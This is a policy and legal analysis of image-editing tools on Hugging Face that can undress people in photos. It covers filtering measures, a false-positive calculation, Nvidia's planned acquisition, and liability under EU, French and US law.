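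A computing provider has filtered what another platform's users could generate before. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how Civitai sent its users' prompts to OctoML, which generated the images on rented Amazon servers. After 404 Media's investigation, OctoML applied a filter for sexual content. A message on Civitai's official Discord channel called the filter "very conservative" and warned that it would probably block some safe images. OctoML had an easier task than Hugging Face would, since it ran one service with a known format. But it was able to apply the filter even though Civitai's users could choose among many models that OctoML had not made.

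Hugging Face could combine several measures that fall short of filtering the entire site:

| Measure | What Hugging Face would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Default filter | Switch on a check in Gradio for tools that edit pictures | Authors who disable it or use other software |
| Condition on free computing | Lend GPUs only to image editors that keep the check on | Rented GPUs and outside providers |
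| Rule for one category | Require a working filter before listing a Space as an image editor | Editors that authors list under another category |
| Automated testing | Submit test pictures to Spaces and act on the failures | Spaces that software can't operate, and changes between tests |

The condition on free computing is the easiest to justify. Hugging Face pays for the hardware and already limits who can use it and for how long, so another condition wouldn't take away anything an author had paid for. An author who objected could rent a GPU. The measure's effect would depend largely on what share of the popular editors use ZeroGPU, which I don't know.

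Most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested on Google Play completed nude swaps despite the store's rule, so rules for a category need to be backed by testing.

Testing would probably be cheap. Suppose Hugging Face had 10,000 image-editing Spaces and each test took a minute of GPU time, including loading the model. Testing all of them would take about 167 hours. Even at $23.50 an hour, the company's highest listed price, this would cost less than $4,000. Staff time for reviewing disputed results would cost more.

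The company would still have to decide what to do with Spaces that failed the test. Most of the models that AI Forensics tested complied with its request, so removing every Space that could undress someone might remove most of the best general editors. It makes more sense to require a filter on the Spaces that fail. Each Space's author would add one or accept Hugging Face's default, and the software would test the Space again.

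Platform-wide filtering would nevertheless take more work than Bouchaud's "easily" implies. The users of the monitored Spaces wrote in 33 languages, and some abusive requests contained no explicit words. Authors would need a way to report the filter's mistakes, and Hugging Face would have to keep the filter working as models changed. The company is large enough to do this, but it would need a permanent team.

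### A hypothetical filter

Even a feasible filter might block too many harmless requests to be worthwhile. Whether it would depends heavily on how common abuse is among the requests it screens.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others. "Abusive" here means a request to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, since no filter can tell whether that person consented. If *p* is the share of requests that are abusive, the share of flags that are right is:

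0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

The top line of the formula is the share of all requests that the filter flags correctly. The bottom line adds the harmless requests it flags by mistake. The table applies the formula to 10,000 requests at three rates of abuse. The highest is the rate on the monitored Spaces, and the middle one is about a quarter of that.

| | 1% abusive | 15% abusive | 61% abusive |
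|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 100 | 1,500 | 6,100 |
| Caught | 95 | 1,425 | 5,795 |
| Missed | 5 | 75 | 305 |
| Harmless requests flagged by mistake | 495 | 425 | 195 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 77% | 97% |

When 1% of requests are abusive, the filter blocks about five harmless requests for every abusive one it catches. When 61% are abusive, it catches about 30 abusive requests for every harmless one it blocks. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but a service with little abuse has far more harmless requests that it can block by mistake.

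This favours starting with image editors. A filter on all Spaces would check huge numbers of requests for things like summaries and translations, and nearly all of its flags could be wrong. On image editors, the same filter would catch far more abusive requests for each wrong flag. This conclusion doesn't depend on the 61% figure being typical. With these error rates, half the flags are right when 5% of requests are abusive, so wrong flags would outnumber right ones only if the true rate were less than about a twelfth of the rate on the monitored Spaces.

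The error rates are invented but plausible, judging by OpenAI's tests of its own checks and Yang and colleagues' results on everyday photographs. A filter that had to work across thousands of Spaces built by different people might be less accurate.

A harmless request has a 5% chance of being blocked, however common abuse is, but the mistakes would not fall evenly. A shop that edits swimwear photos might run into the filter every day, while someone who restores old landscapes might never notice it. The 95% applies to each request, so someone who keeps rewording a request has more chances to get through. The filter would therefore work better with a limit on repeated attempts. ZeroGPU's daily limits on computing time already restrict such attempts to some extent.

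### Objections to filtering image editors

Such a filter would have to examine private photos, but these already pass through Hugging Face's computers whenever it runs the model, and software can check a picture in memory without storing it or showing it to anyone. Human review would be more intrusive. If staff looked at every flagged picture, about 84% would be harmless at a 1% rate of abuse, compared with about 3% at a 61% rate, so limiting the filter to image editors would also protect privacy. Hugging Face could exempt private Spaces, which companies may use for confidential work, and block flagged requests automatically without keeping the pictures. It would still need a separate policy for uploads that appear to be CSAM, which it could not treat like other mistakes or refusals.

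Nudity also has legitimate uses. An art historian may want to restore a painting of a nude, and an adult may want a nude edit of their own photo. A well-designed filter could compare the upload with the result and act only when the edit adds nudity or sexual content, which would allow the restoration. It could also exempt Spaces that generate images from text alone, though people could still use those to make sexual images of celebrities. The filter would block the adult's edit of their own photo because it could not distinguish it from an edit made by a stranger. That is a real drawback, but the adult could still run the model on a private computer, whereas a woman whose photo is uploaded by a stranger has no way to refuse.

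Small developers might struggle with the extra work, since many Spaces are the unpaid project of one person. This is a strong objection to making every author build a filter, but a weak one if Hugging Face supplies it. A small classifier runs in a fraction of a second, much less time than an editor takes to make a picture, though the larger guard models would take longer. Checking the instruction first could save computing time, because at the rate of abuse on the monitored Spaces, the hypothetical filter would stop about 60% of requests before the model ran, including the few it flagged by mistake. Developers would still have to deal with visitors whose harmless edits were blocked, and Hugging Face should give them a simple way to report errors.

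The most serious objection is that abusers would go elsewhere. Many websites exist only to sell nudification. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a review of 85 of them, which estimated the business could be worth up to $36 million a year. Lawsuits and moderation had shut some down, but the industry as a whole had adapted. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* later described these services as "as entrenched as ever". People can also download an open-weight editor and run it at home, where Hugging Face's filters would not apply.

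After Civitai banned models of real people, some of that material moved to Hugging Face. But 404 Media's count included only about a tenth of the models known to have disappeared from Civitai, which suggests that only part of the banned material moves elsewhere, even when people organise to save it. The count doesn't show that nine-tenths of the abuse stopped, because a single popular file can serve thousands of people.

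Visitors to a website or a Space may be easier to deter than the people who organised those re-uploads. An ordinary Space is free, works in a browser and is hosted on a reputable site. To use a dedicated service, people have to find it, and they usually have to pay and trust it with their card details. A teenager who would try a free editor on a classmate's photo may not do all that. But some dedicated services charge only a few cents or show ads instead, so switching may take a determined user little extra effort. Nobody has measured how many of Hugging Face's users would switch.

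The objection would also justify inaction by every other company that supplies these services. Mantzarlis reports that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that 53 let users sign in through Google. Each of these companies could argue that the sites would find another supplier. If all of them accepted that argument, the services would never become harder or more expensive to run. A filter on Hugging Face would reduce abuse more if other companies also acted, but it doesn't need to eliminate abuse to be worthwhile.

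### Nvidia's planned purchase

Hugging Face may soon have an owner with far more computing power and money. On 3 September Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI, agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, Nvidia told the US securities regulator that about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and that it expected the deal to close in the first half of 2027. Employees would receive up to $1 billion in shares as an incentive to stay.

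Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face has not closed. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the US Justice Department is examining how the deal would affect competition, including whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. Jensen Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, but the board reinstated him eleven days later. As of 4 December, the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators agreed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until the deal closes, Hugging Face remains a separate company responsible for its own moderation.

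Nvidia has made no specific promise about sexual deepfakes. In the announcement, Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's "reliability, safety, model evaluation, inference and deployment capabilities", but he did not explain what "safety" covered. He also promised that Hugging Face would stay open and that developers would choose the models they wanted. A filter on image editors would be compatible with that promise, because developers could still publish and download any model that the rules allow.

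Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would clearly give the company the means to moderate, making cost a poor excuse for inaction. Hassan's letter quotes a lead AI Forensics researcher, who argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not exempt Hugging Face from responsibility for these tools.

Ownership by Nvidia could also make moderation more contentious. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so a competitor whose image editor failed a safety test might suspect favouritism. Hugging Face could reduce that suspicion by publishing its criteria and running the same test on Nvidia's models.

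## Liability in the European Union and the French referrals

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI tools intended for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to general image editors that can easily make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An unfiltered Space that undresses people on a plain request would probably fall under the ban, and its author is the party most likely to be responsible. Hugging Face's liability is less certain and depends largely on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which protects companies from liability for content they store for others until they know it is illegal.

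Bouchaud and Semenzin drew no legal conclusions from their findings. They and their colleagues who tested live Spaces in August collected their evidence before the ban applied, so a regulator would have to test a Space again to show that it breaks the law now.

### From Grok to the ban

The European Commission did not plan this ban when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The package was meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and give companies more time to comply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the proposal did not mention nudification.

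Weeks later, people began using Grok to undress women and girls in photos on a large scale. Fedorczyk points out in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* that Grok could also post the results publicly on X, the social network it belongs to, so making an image and spreading it became almost a single step. X responded in part by limiting image generation to paying subscribers.

Spain proposed adding a ban to the package. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected by late February, Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package, and Germany said it was still examining the text. The Council included a ban in its negotiating position in March. On 16 June the European Parliament approved the agreed version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA* (2026) reported. Politicians called the measure the "Grok amendment", according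 to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the day before AI Forensics published its report. Bouchaud and Semenzin's statement that the Council had yet to adopt the package was therefore already out of date.

### What the ban covers

The regulation adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular edit. The other concerns CSAM. Both prohibit placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it, under conditions that differ for providers and users.

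The definitions exclude some edits that many people would consider abusive:

| Edit | Inside the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clothed photo of a real woman becomes a realistic nude without her consent | Yes | It shows an identifiable person's intimate parts |
| The same photo, with a bikini in place of her clothes | No | Her intimate parts stay hidden |
| A realistic nude of an invented adult | No | It shows no identifiable person |
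| A cartoonish nude of a real woman | No | The depiction is not realistic |
| Better lighting in an existing nude photo | No | The edit exposes nothing more |
| Greater exposure in an existing, partly nude photo, without consent | Yes | The edit reveals more of the person's intimate parts |
| A realistic sexual image of an invented child | Yes | The ban on CSAM includes synthetic material |

The ban would therefore not cover many of the images that prompted it, since Grok often left women in underwear or bikinis. It would probably also not cover some of the edits that users requested from the monitored Spaces, such as putting a woman in a sexual pose while keeping her dressed. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge the criticism that the wording is too narrow.

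AI Forensics' test of nine tools produced no prohibited image, because the woman in the picture was not a real person. The test is still relevant because the ban on supplying a tool depends on what the tool can foreseeably do with a picture of someone real.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

A company that supplies an AI system breaks the rule if it intends the system to make the prohibited material, as the operator of a dedicated undressing site does. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that the company observes or hears about.

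The regulation's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, detecting abuse and giving people a way to report it. The regulation does not require every system to have all of these. A measure has to be reasonable for the particular system, and it is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood.

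Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently". A service that showed forbidden sexual images for about one in two hundred hostile prompts, as OpenAI's did in the company's own test, would have a good argument that it complies. A Space that relied only on the SafetyChecker would have a weaker argument, because better methods now exist. Terms of use that forbid nudification would almost certainly not be enough on their own. The recitals count usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, but the audit of face-swap apps found that such terms made no difference to whether an app blocked nudity.

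Safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, such as rewording a refused request. They do not have to withstand significant technical modification, which presumably includes retraining the model on pornography. LoRAs are harder to classify because training one takes some skill, but loading a ready-made one into a compatible editor can take a single line of code. Lawyers could argue about which step matters.

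To stay lawful, suppliers of tools intended for sexual images also need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A general editor that blocks all sexual edits of people would not need this.

### Who is responsible for an image editor in a Space

Suppose a small software company in Lyon publishes a Space that loads another developer's open-weight image editor. The company adds a web form but no filter, and runs the Space on Hugging Face's free hardware. A visitor uploads a photo of a colleague and asks the editor to undress her, and the editor produces a nude image of her.

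The outcome was foreseeable because most of the editors in AI Forensics' test readily complied. A regulator could repeat the request to check that the outcome was reproducible. If the model has no safeguards either, the Space would very probably meet both conditions of the ban.

#### The Space's author

The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The Lyon company did not train the model, but it combined the model with an interface and published the result as its own tool, so it fits the definition well.

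A student who published the same Space as a weekend project would have a better defence. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a hobby may not qualify. A regulator could instead argue that the student had put the system into service, which means supplying it to a deployer or for one's own use. But the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, and many visitors to a free Space presumably fall into that group.

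The amended Act applies to providers that supply systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American or Chinese company whose Space is open to European visitors would probably be covered, though collecting a fine could be difficult.

#### The model's developer

The ban refers to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. Its recitals describe a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only weights can therefore argue that it has not supplied a system. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital rights site, Alexandersson (2026) considers it unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights. He thinks it may cover someone who adapts a general model to undress people in images and supplies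 a finished system.

A reasonable counterargument is that lawmakers evidently expected some people who release AI openly to have duties under the ban. The examples of safeguards include data cleaning and refusal training, which usually only a model's developer can carry out, and the recitals mention open-source releases when discussing what corrections a provider can reasonably make.

The answer may depend on what the developer publishes. A file of weights is clearly a model. Weights packaged with a ready-to-use photo-editing program look more like a system, and a developer that runs its own demonstration Space is the provider of that Space. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) also seem to see a gap here, since they recommend in *Targeted and Ignored* that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

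The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5. A provider of a prohibited system therefore clearly cannot avoid the prohibition by publishing its code. However, losing the exemption does not turn a model into a system or make a host its provider.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is clearly the provider of any image editor it builds and publishes itself. The definition of a provider fits the company poorly for Spaces that other people publish, because it neither developed those tools nor offered them under its own name. A lawyer for a victim could answer that the page carries Hugging Face's branding and web address, that the company ranks the Space among other editors, and that its processors produce the image. The recitals also mention providers that keep effective control "through a platform or a web interface", but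 that passage describes what such providers should do and does not make every platform a provider.

The AI Act also has a category for distributors, companies in the supply chain that make someone else's system available, and Hugging Face may be one. The ban covers placing a system on the market, which the Act defines as making it available for the first time, and the system's developer has arguably already done that. On this reading, the ban does not directly apply to a company that only passes a system on.

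Hugging Face could also be a deployer, meaning someone who uses a system under their own authority, because it runs the software. This would make little difference, because a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, and nothing suggests that Hugging Face lends its hardware for that purpose.

#### The user

The visitor in the example did have that purpose. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban targets users who create such images as well as companies, and Alexandersson writes that private individuals now break the law by doing so. The ban's text supports this less than they suggest, because it prohibits use by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional activity.

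Someone who sells fake nude images to order easily counts as a deployer, but someone who makes one of a colleague out of spite, on a home computer, may not. An authority could argue that abusing another person is never purely personal, especially if the user shares the picture. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in an early data protection case, *Lindqvist* (2003), when it refused to treat publishing on a web page open to everyone as a private activity. But the argument is untested for this ban, and national criminal law is a more obvious way to punish individuals.

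### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If the Lyon company had a turnover of €200,000, it could be fined at most €14,000. For companies in the next size category, which the Act calls small mid-caps, the lower limit also applies to some other violations, but not to violations of the nudification ban.

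Fines are therefore a weak threat against the very small companies that publish many Spaces. These companies may worry more about losing the Space, because authorities can order a provider to withdraw a system from the market. Large companies face much larger fines. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, an authority might try to calculate the 7% on the whole group's turnover, since EU law often treats a parent company and its subsidiary as one undertaking. This would apply only if Hugging Face itself had broken the ban.

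Enforcement is split between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms. The Lyon company used someone else's model, so a national authority would normally handle the case.

A week before the ban began to apply, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported. Belgium had chosen its telecommunications regulator for the main enforcement role, but its parliament had not voted on the necessary law or set a date for the vote.

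Victims and campaign groups can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission published draft guidelines on interpreting the ban the day it took effect, and asked for comments by 8 January 2027. Guidelines could clarify the position of hosts and model developers but would not settle it, because the Commission describes its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

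### When a host is liable

The AI Act leaves the DSA's protections for hosts intact. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for that information if it does not know the information is illegal. Once the company knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly to remove the information or block access to it. In claims for damages, a host can also lose the protection by ignoring facts that make the illegality obvious.

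Article 16 requires hosts to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A report gives the host knowledge of that content if a careful company could recognise from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. General awareness that people misuse a service is not enough. A list of specific Spaces' addresses, with test results for each, would therefore put much more pressure on Hugging Face than the finding that 3% of popular Spaces check their output. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not say whether the findings they sent the company in advance included such a list.

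Article 8 prohibits EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity, so a government could not use the DSA to make Hugging Face inspect all 1.5 million Spaces. The company can still inspect them voluntarily, and under Article 7 a host does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. Courts and authorities can also order a host to end or prevent a specific violation. It is debatable whether an order to filter every image editor would be specific enough, even though the company could build such a filter for most of the popular ones.

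Shultz and colleagues consider these rules inadequate for sexual deepfakes. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, including about one in six of the women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 members had pages in their names that linked to tools for making such images. The researchers object that EU law applies after the harm, relies on victims to find and report the images, and sets no fixed deadline for removal. Their figures come from deepfake sites, not Hugging Face. A woman whose photo someone edits in a Space is even worse off under this system, because she can't report an image that only the user has seen.

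#### Whether a tool can be illegal content

These duties apply to illegal content, but a Space that can undress people is a tool. The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity", including the provision of services. Someone who wanted Hugging Face to remove such a Space could argue that its page and code are information related to the illegal activity of supplying an AI system prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act. This argument was much harder to make before the prohibition began to apply on 2 December.

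It works best for a Space that advertises undressing, because a moderator could recognise the problem from the page without technical knowledge.

Hugging Face would have good counterarguments about a general image editor. The same code can restore a family photo, and the law does not prohibit an editor merely because it can draw nudity. Whether the editor violates the law depends on whether its safeguards are adequate, which a host can't judge by looking at the page. A moderator might have to test the Space, examine the model and decide what the state of the art requires, which resembles the detailed legal analysis that the DSA does not expect of hosts.

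This defence weakens if the report comes with proof. A complainant could send the Space's address, a harmless test picture of an invented adult, the plain request and the undressed result, and point out that the code contains no filter. Hugging Face could repeat the test in minutes, so although it might still dispute the law, it could hardly claim that it didn't know what the Space did.

#### Whether running the tool weakens the protection

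Article 6 protects the storage of information that a user provides. That description fits the Space's code much better than the finished picture. A program running on Hugging Face's processors, at the company's expense, generated the nude image of the colleague in Lyon, which nobody had uploaded, and sent it to the visitor. A lawyer for the colleague could argue that the company did more than store information, so the protection doesn't extend to the image.

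The Court of Justice has also limited the protection to hosts that play a neutral role. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it ruled that a marketplace could lose the protection by helping sellers promote their offers or present them better. Besides storing Spaces, Hugging Face ranks them and lends some of them free hardware.

Hugging Face could reply that hosts have always run their customers' programs. An ordinary web server executes code whenever someone opens a page. The DSA's recitals also include cloud computing among hosting services. The author chose the program, the visitor chose the photo and the instruction, and the hardware processed them automatically without any employee seeing them. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice found that automatic indexing, search and recommendations did not by themselves give a platform specific knowledge of illegal uploads. Running a program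 for a few seconds arguably gives a host no more knowledge of illegal use than those functions do.

Each side is partly right, because the stored code and the generated images are different kinds of information. Hugging Face probably keeps its protection for the code until it receives a convincing report, but its claim to protection for images generated on its own hardware is weaker. Losing the protection would not automatically make the company liable. A victim would still have to show that Hugging Face had broken some other law, because the DSA only prevents liability that would otherwise exist.

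Data protection law is one possible basis for liability. In *Russmedia* (2025), a woman sued an online marketplace over an advertisement that used her photos and falsely offered sexual services in her name. The Court of Justice ruled that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement, and that it could not use the protection for hosts to avoid its data protection duties. The ruling shows that Article 6 is not a complete defence, but it may not apply to Spaces, because the advertisement was public and a Space normally shows its result only to the person who asked for it.

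### The directive on violence against women

EU criminal law in this area concerns publication more than creation. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexual material of someone without their consent and then making it available to the public. The material must make the person appear to engage in sexually explicit activity, and the conduct must be likely to cause them serious harm. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put these rules into national law.

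A man who makes a nude image from a colleague's photo and keeps it on his phone would not commit this offence. Even if he posted it, he might argue that a woman standing naked is not engaged in sexually explicit activity. The AI Act's ban avoids that problem by listing intimate parts separately.

The directive sets a minimum that countries can exceed. France already punishes people who share AI-made sexual images of someone without that person's consent, with up to three years in prison if they share them online.

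### The French referrals

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom, as Loupia reported on 30 July. The three bodies have different powers, none of which clearly applies to a general image editor with no filter.

The Commission directly supervises online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for violating the DSA. Hugging Face had more than 18 million users worldwide in September, according to Nvidia's chief executive. The threshold also counts visitors without accounts, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Hugging Face may well fall below it. The Commission could not use the AI Act's ban in July, because the ban would not apply for another four months.

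Officers at Pharos, the police reporting platform, can pass a case to investigators, order websites to remove CSAM and have internet providers block sites that refuse. They are well placed to act on requests that targeted children, but AI Forensics recorded no identifying details about the users who made them, so investigators would have to look for other records. Pharos can also forward reports about adult victims, but its power to order removals does not cover intimate images of adults.

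Arcom, the media regulator, also supervises online platforms in France under the DSA. It can demand information from a company, order the company to end a violation and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover. The DSA gives the lead in supervising a company to the country where it has its main EU establishment. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, and if that is its main establishment, Arcom is the most suitable of the three. It could examine whether Hugging Face handles reports properly and acts on them quickly, without first deciding whether every unfiltered editor is illegal.

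When the ban took effect on 2 December, the European Commission announced requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta. It asked what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. The announcement did not mention Hugging Face.

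## Liability in the United States and the United Kingdom

US federal law has no equivalent of the EU's ban on image editors without reasonable safeguards. Its main statute on sexual deepfakes applies when someone publishes an image or threatens to publish one. England and Wales also punish the person who makes the image, even if nobody else sees it. In both places, the author or host of a general-purpose editor is much harder to hold responsible, although some US states are trying to do so.

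### Senator Hassan's questions

Senator Hassan addressed her letter of 30 July to Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. She wrote as the ranking member, or most senior minority-party member, of the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy and cannot propose legislation. Her letter is a request, and Hugging Face would face no legal penalty for not answering it.

In the text published by the Joint Economic Committee, Hassan asks what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public, and how Hugging Face ensured that such tools followed its rules. She asks separately about safeguards against NCII and against sexual content involving minors. She also asks how many tools Hugging Face has identified as capable of producing NCII since the report, how many it has removed or otherwise acted against, and when it expects to close the "gap" in safeguards that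 it acknowledged.

Hassan also questions the company's statement that it could not filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. She asks whether it ever tried, and which technical limitations prevented it. A detailed answer could settle much of the dispute over filtering, because outsiders can only infer what the company's systems can inspect. The number of tools the company has identified could also matter in court, because liability under several of the relevant laws depends on what a company knew.

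Like some of the press coverage, her letter refers to sexual deepfakes of "women and children", which goes further than AI Forensics' findings.

Hassan set a deadline of 20 August, but neither she nor Hugging Face appears to have published a reply. By early December, no federal agency or state attorney general appears to have announced action against the company over these Spaces. US authorities have concentrated on Grok and on websites dedicated to deepfakes. In September, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual images of about 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

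### The Take It Down Act

The main U.S. federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the president signed on 19 May 2025. The criminal offence it created took effect that day, and its requirement that certain platforms remove images took effect a year later.

For an AI-made image of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove that someone knowingly used an online service to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The image must be intimate and, to a reasonable viewer, indistinguishable from a real one. It must not show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and it must not concern a matter of public interest. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm, which can be psychological or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors, it is three years, and the prosecutor instead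 has to prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Images that meet the federal definition of CSAM fall under other laws.

Suppose a man uses a Space to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result on his computer. He has not published anything, so he has not committed this offence. If he tries to intimidate her or extort money by threatening to post the image, he could face up to 18 months in prison, even if he never posts it. Even if she had agreed to the edit, he would still need her consent to publish it.

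A prosecutor might argue that the Space's author published the image by sending it to the man. In defamation law, communicating a statement to one other person can count as publication, and the Act does not define the word. But the argument would probably fail because the offence also requires the publisher to act knowingly. The Space answers requests automatically, so its author does not know about the colleague or her image.

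### Whether Hugging Face is a covered platform

The removal duty applies to a "covered platform", meaning a website or app that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for user-generated content or makes NCII available as a regular part of its business.

Hugging Face probably meets the first description. Users supply most of the site's content, and AI Forensics (2026) describes blog posts and discussion threads alongside the models and Spaces. The Act's examples of user-generated content include games, so software is not obviously excluded. Hugging Face could object that "forum" poorly describes a site that people use mainly to store and run software. It would have a much stronger objection to the other description, because its rules prohibit NCII.

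The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Before the deadline, its chairman sent reminders to large platforms. FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists 15 companies, including Amazon, Meta and Reddit but not Hugging Face. Hugging Face's absence has little legal significance, because the Act does not limit the duty to companies that received a letter.

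On 20 May 2026 the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools. Its template letter (FTC, 2026) states that staff had "reason to believe" the recipient was a covered platform, so staff are willing to apply the Act to services that generate images as well as to social networks. But the letter is not a formal finding and does not specify which part of the definition the companies met. It warns them about lacking a way to request removal, not about undressing people. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

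If Hugging Face is covered, it must give people a clear way to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, it must take down the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details and enough information to locate the image. Hugging Face's ordinary reporting procedure, which opens a public discussion, would be a poor way to collect this information.

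The duty could help a woman whose nude image appears in a dataset or on a model's page, where creators can display sample pictures. It would not help the colleague in the example, because nobody published her image on the platform and she could not say where it was. The duty also does not cover the tools themselves, so Hugging Face could comply with the Act by removing a sample picture within 48 hours, even if it left up the model that made the picture.

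### Section 230

If the colleague sued Hugging Face for its part in making the image, the company would probably rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so a service can lose this protection by helping to make the material.

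Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding a flatmate. The site was responsible for a search system it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether someone had children, but not for discriminatory preferences that users typed into an open text box.

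A lawyer for the colleague would argue that the editor created the nude image. The man uploaded a clothed photo and typed a few words, and the software, running on Hugging Face's processors, invented the naked body that makes the picture unlawful. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) accepts a similar view of chatbots, treating the chatbot as the provider of what it writes, but warns that excluding generative AI from Section 230 could hold back innovation.

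Hugging Face would answer that it supplied a neutral tool, because the same hardware removes backgrounds from holiday photos and the company did not choose the colleague's picture or ask for her to be naked. Courts have used similar reasoning to protect search engines that automatically suggest search terms, and social networks whose algorithms treat harmful posts like any others. But those systems mostly arrange or repeat what other people have written, while an image editor adds content that nobody supplied. The comparison with the open text box therefore applies better to the man's instruction than to the image the editor produced.

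The argument that the software helps create the image seems stronger, but it doesn't establish that Hugging Face is responsible for the software. Even if a court rejects the idea that the user alone provided the output, the company can argue that it is information provided by the user and the Space's author. xAI would find it harder to make this argument about Grok, because it built and ran the model and offered it under its own name.

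The Space's author is in a weaker legal position than the host, particularly if the program does more than pass along the visitor's words. An author who writes an undressing instruction into the program, so that a visitor only has to upload a photo, has contributed directly to the illegality, in a way that resembles the search system on Roommates.com. An author can more plausibly blame the user if the program is a general editor with an empty text box.

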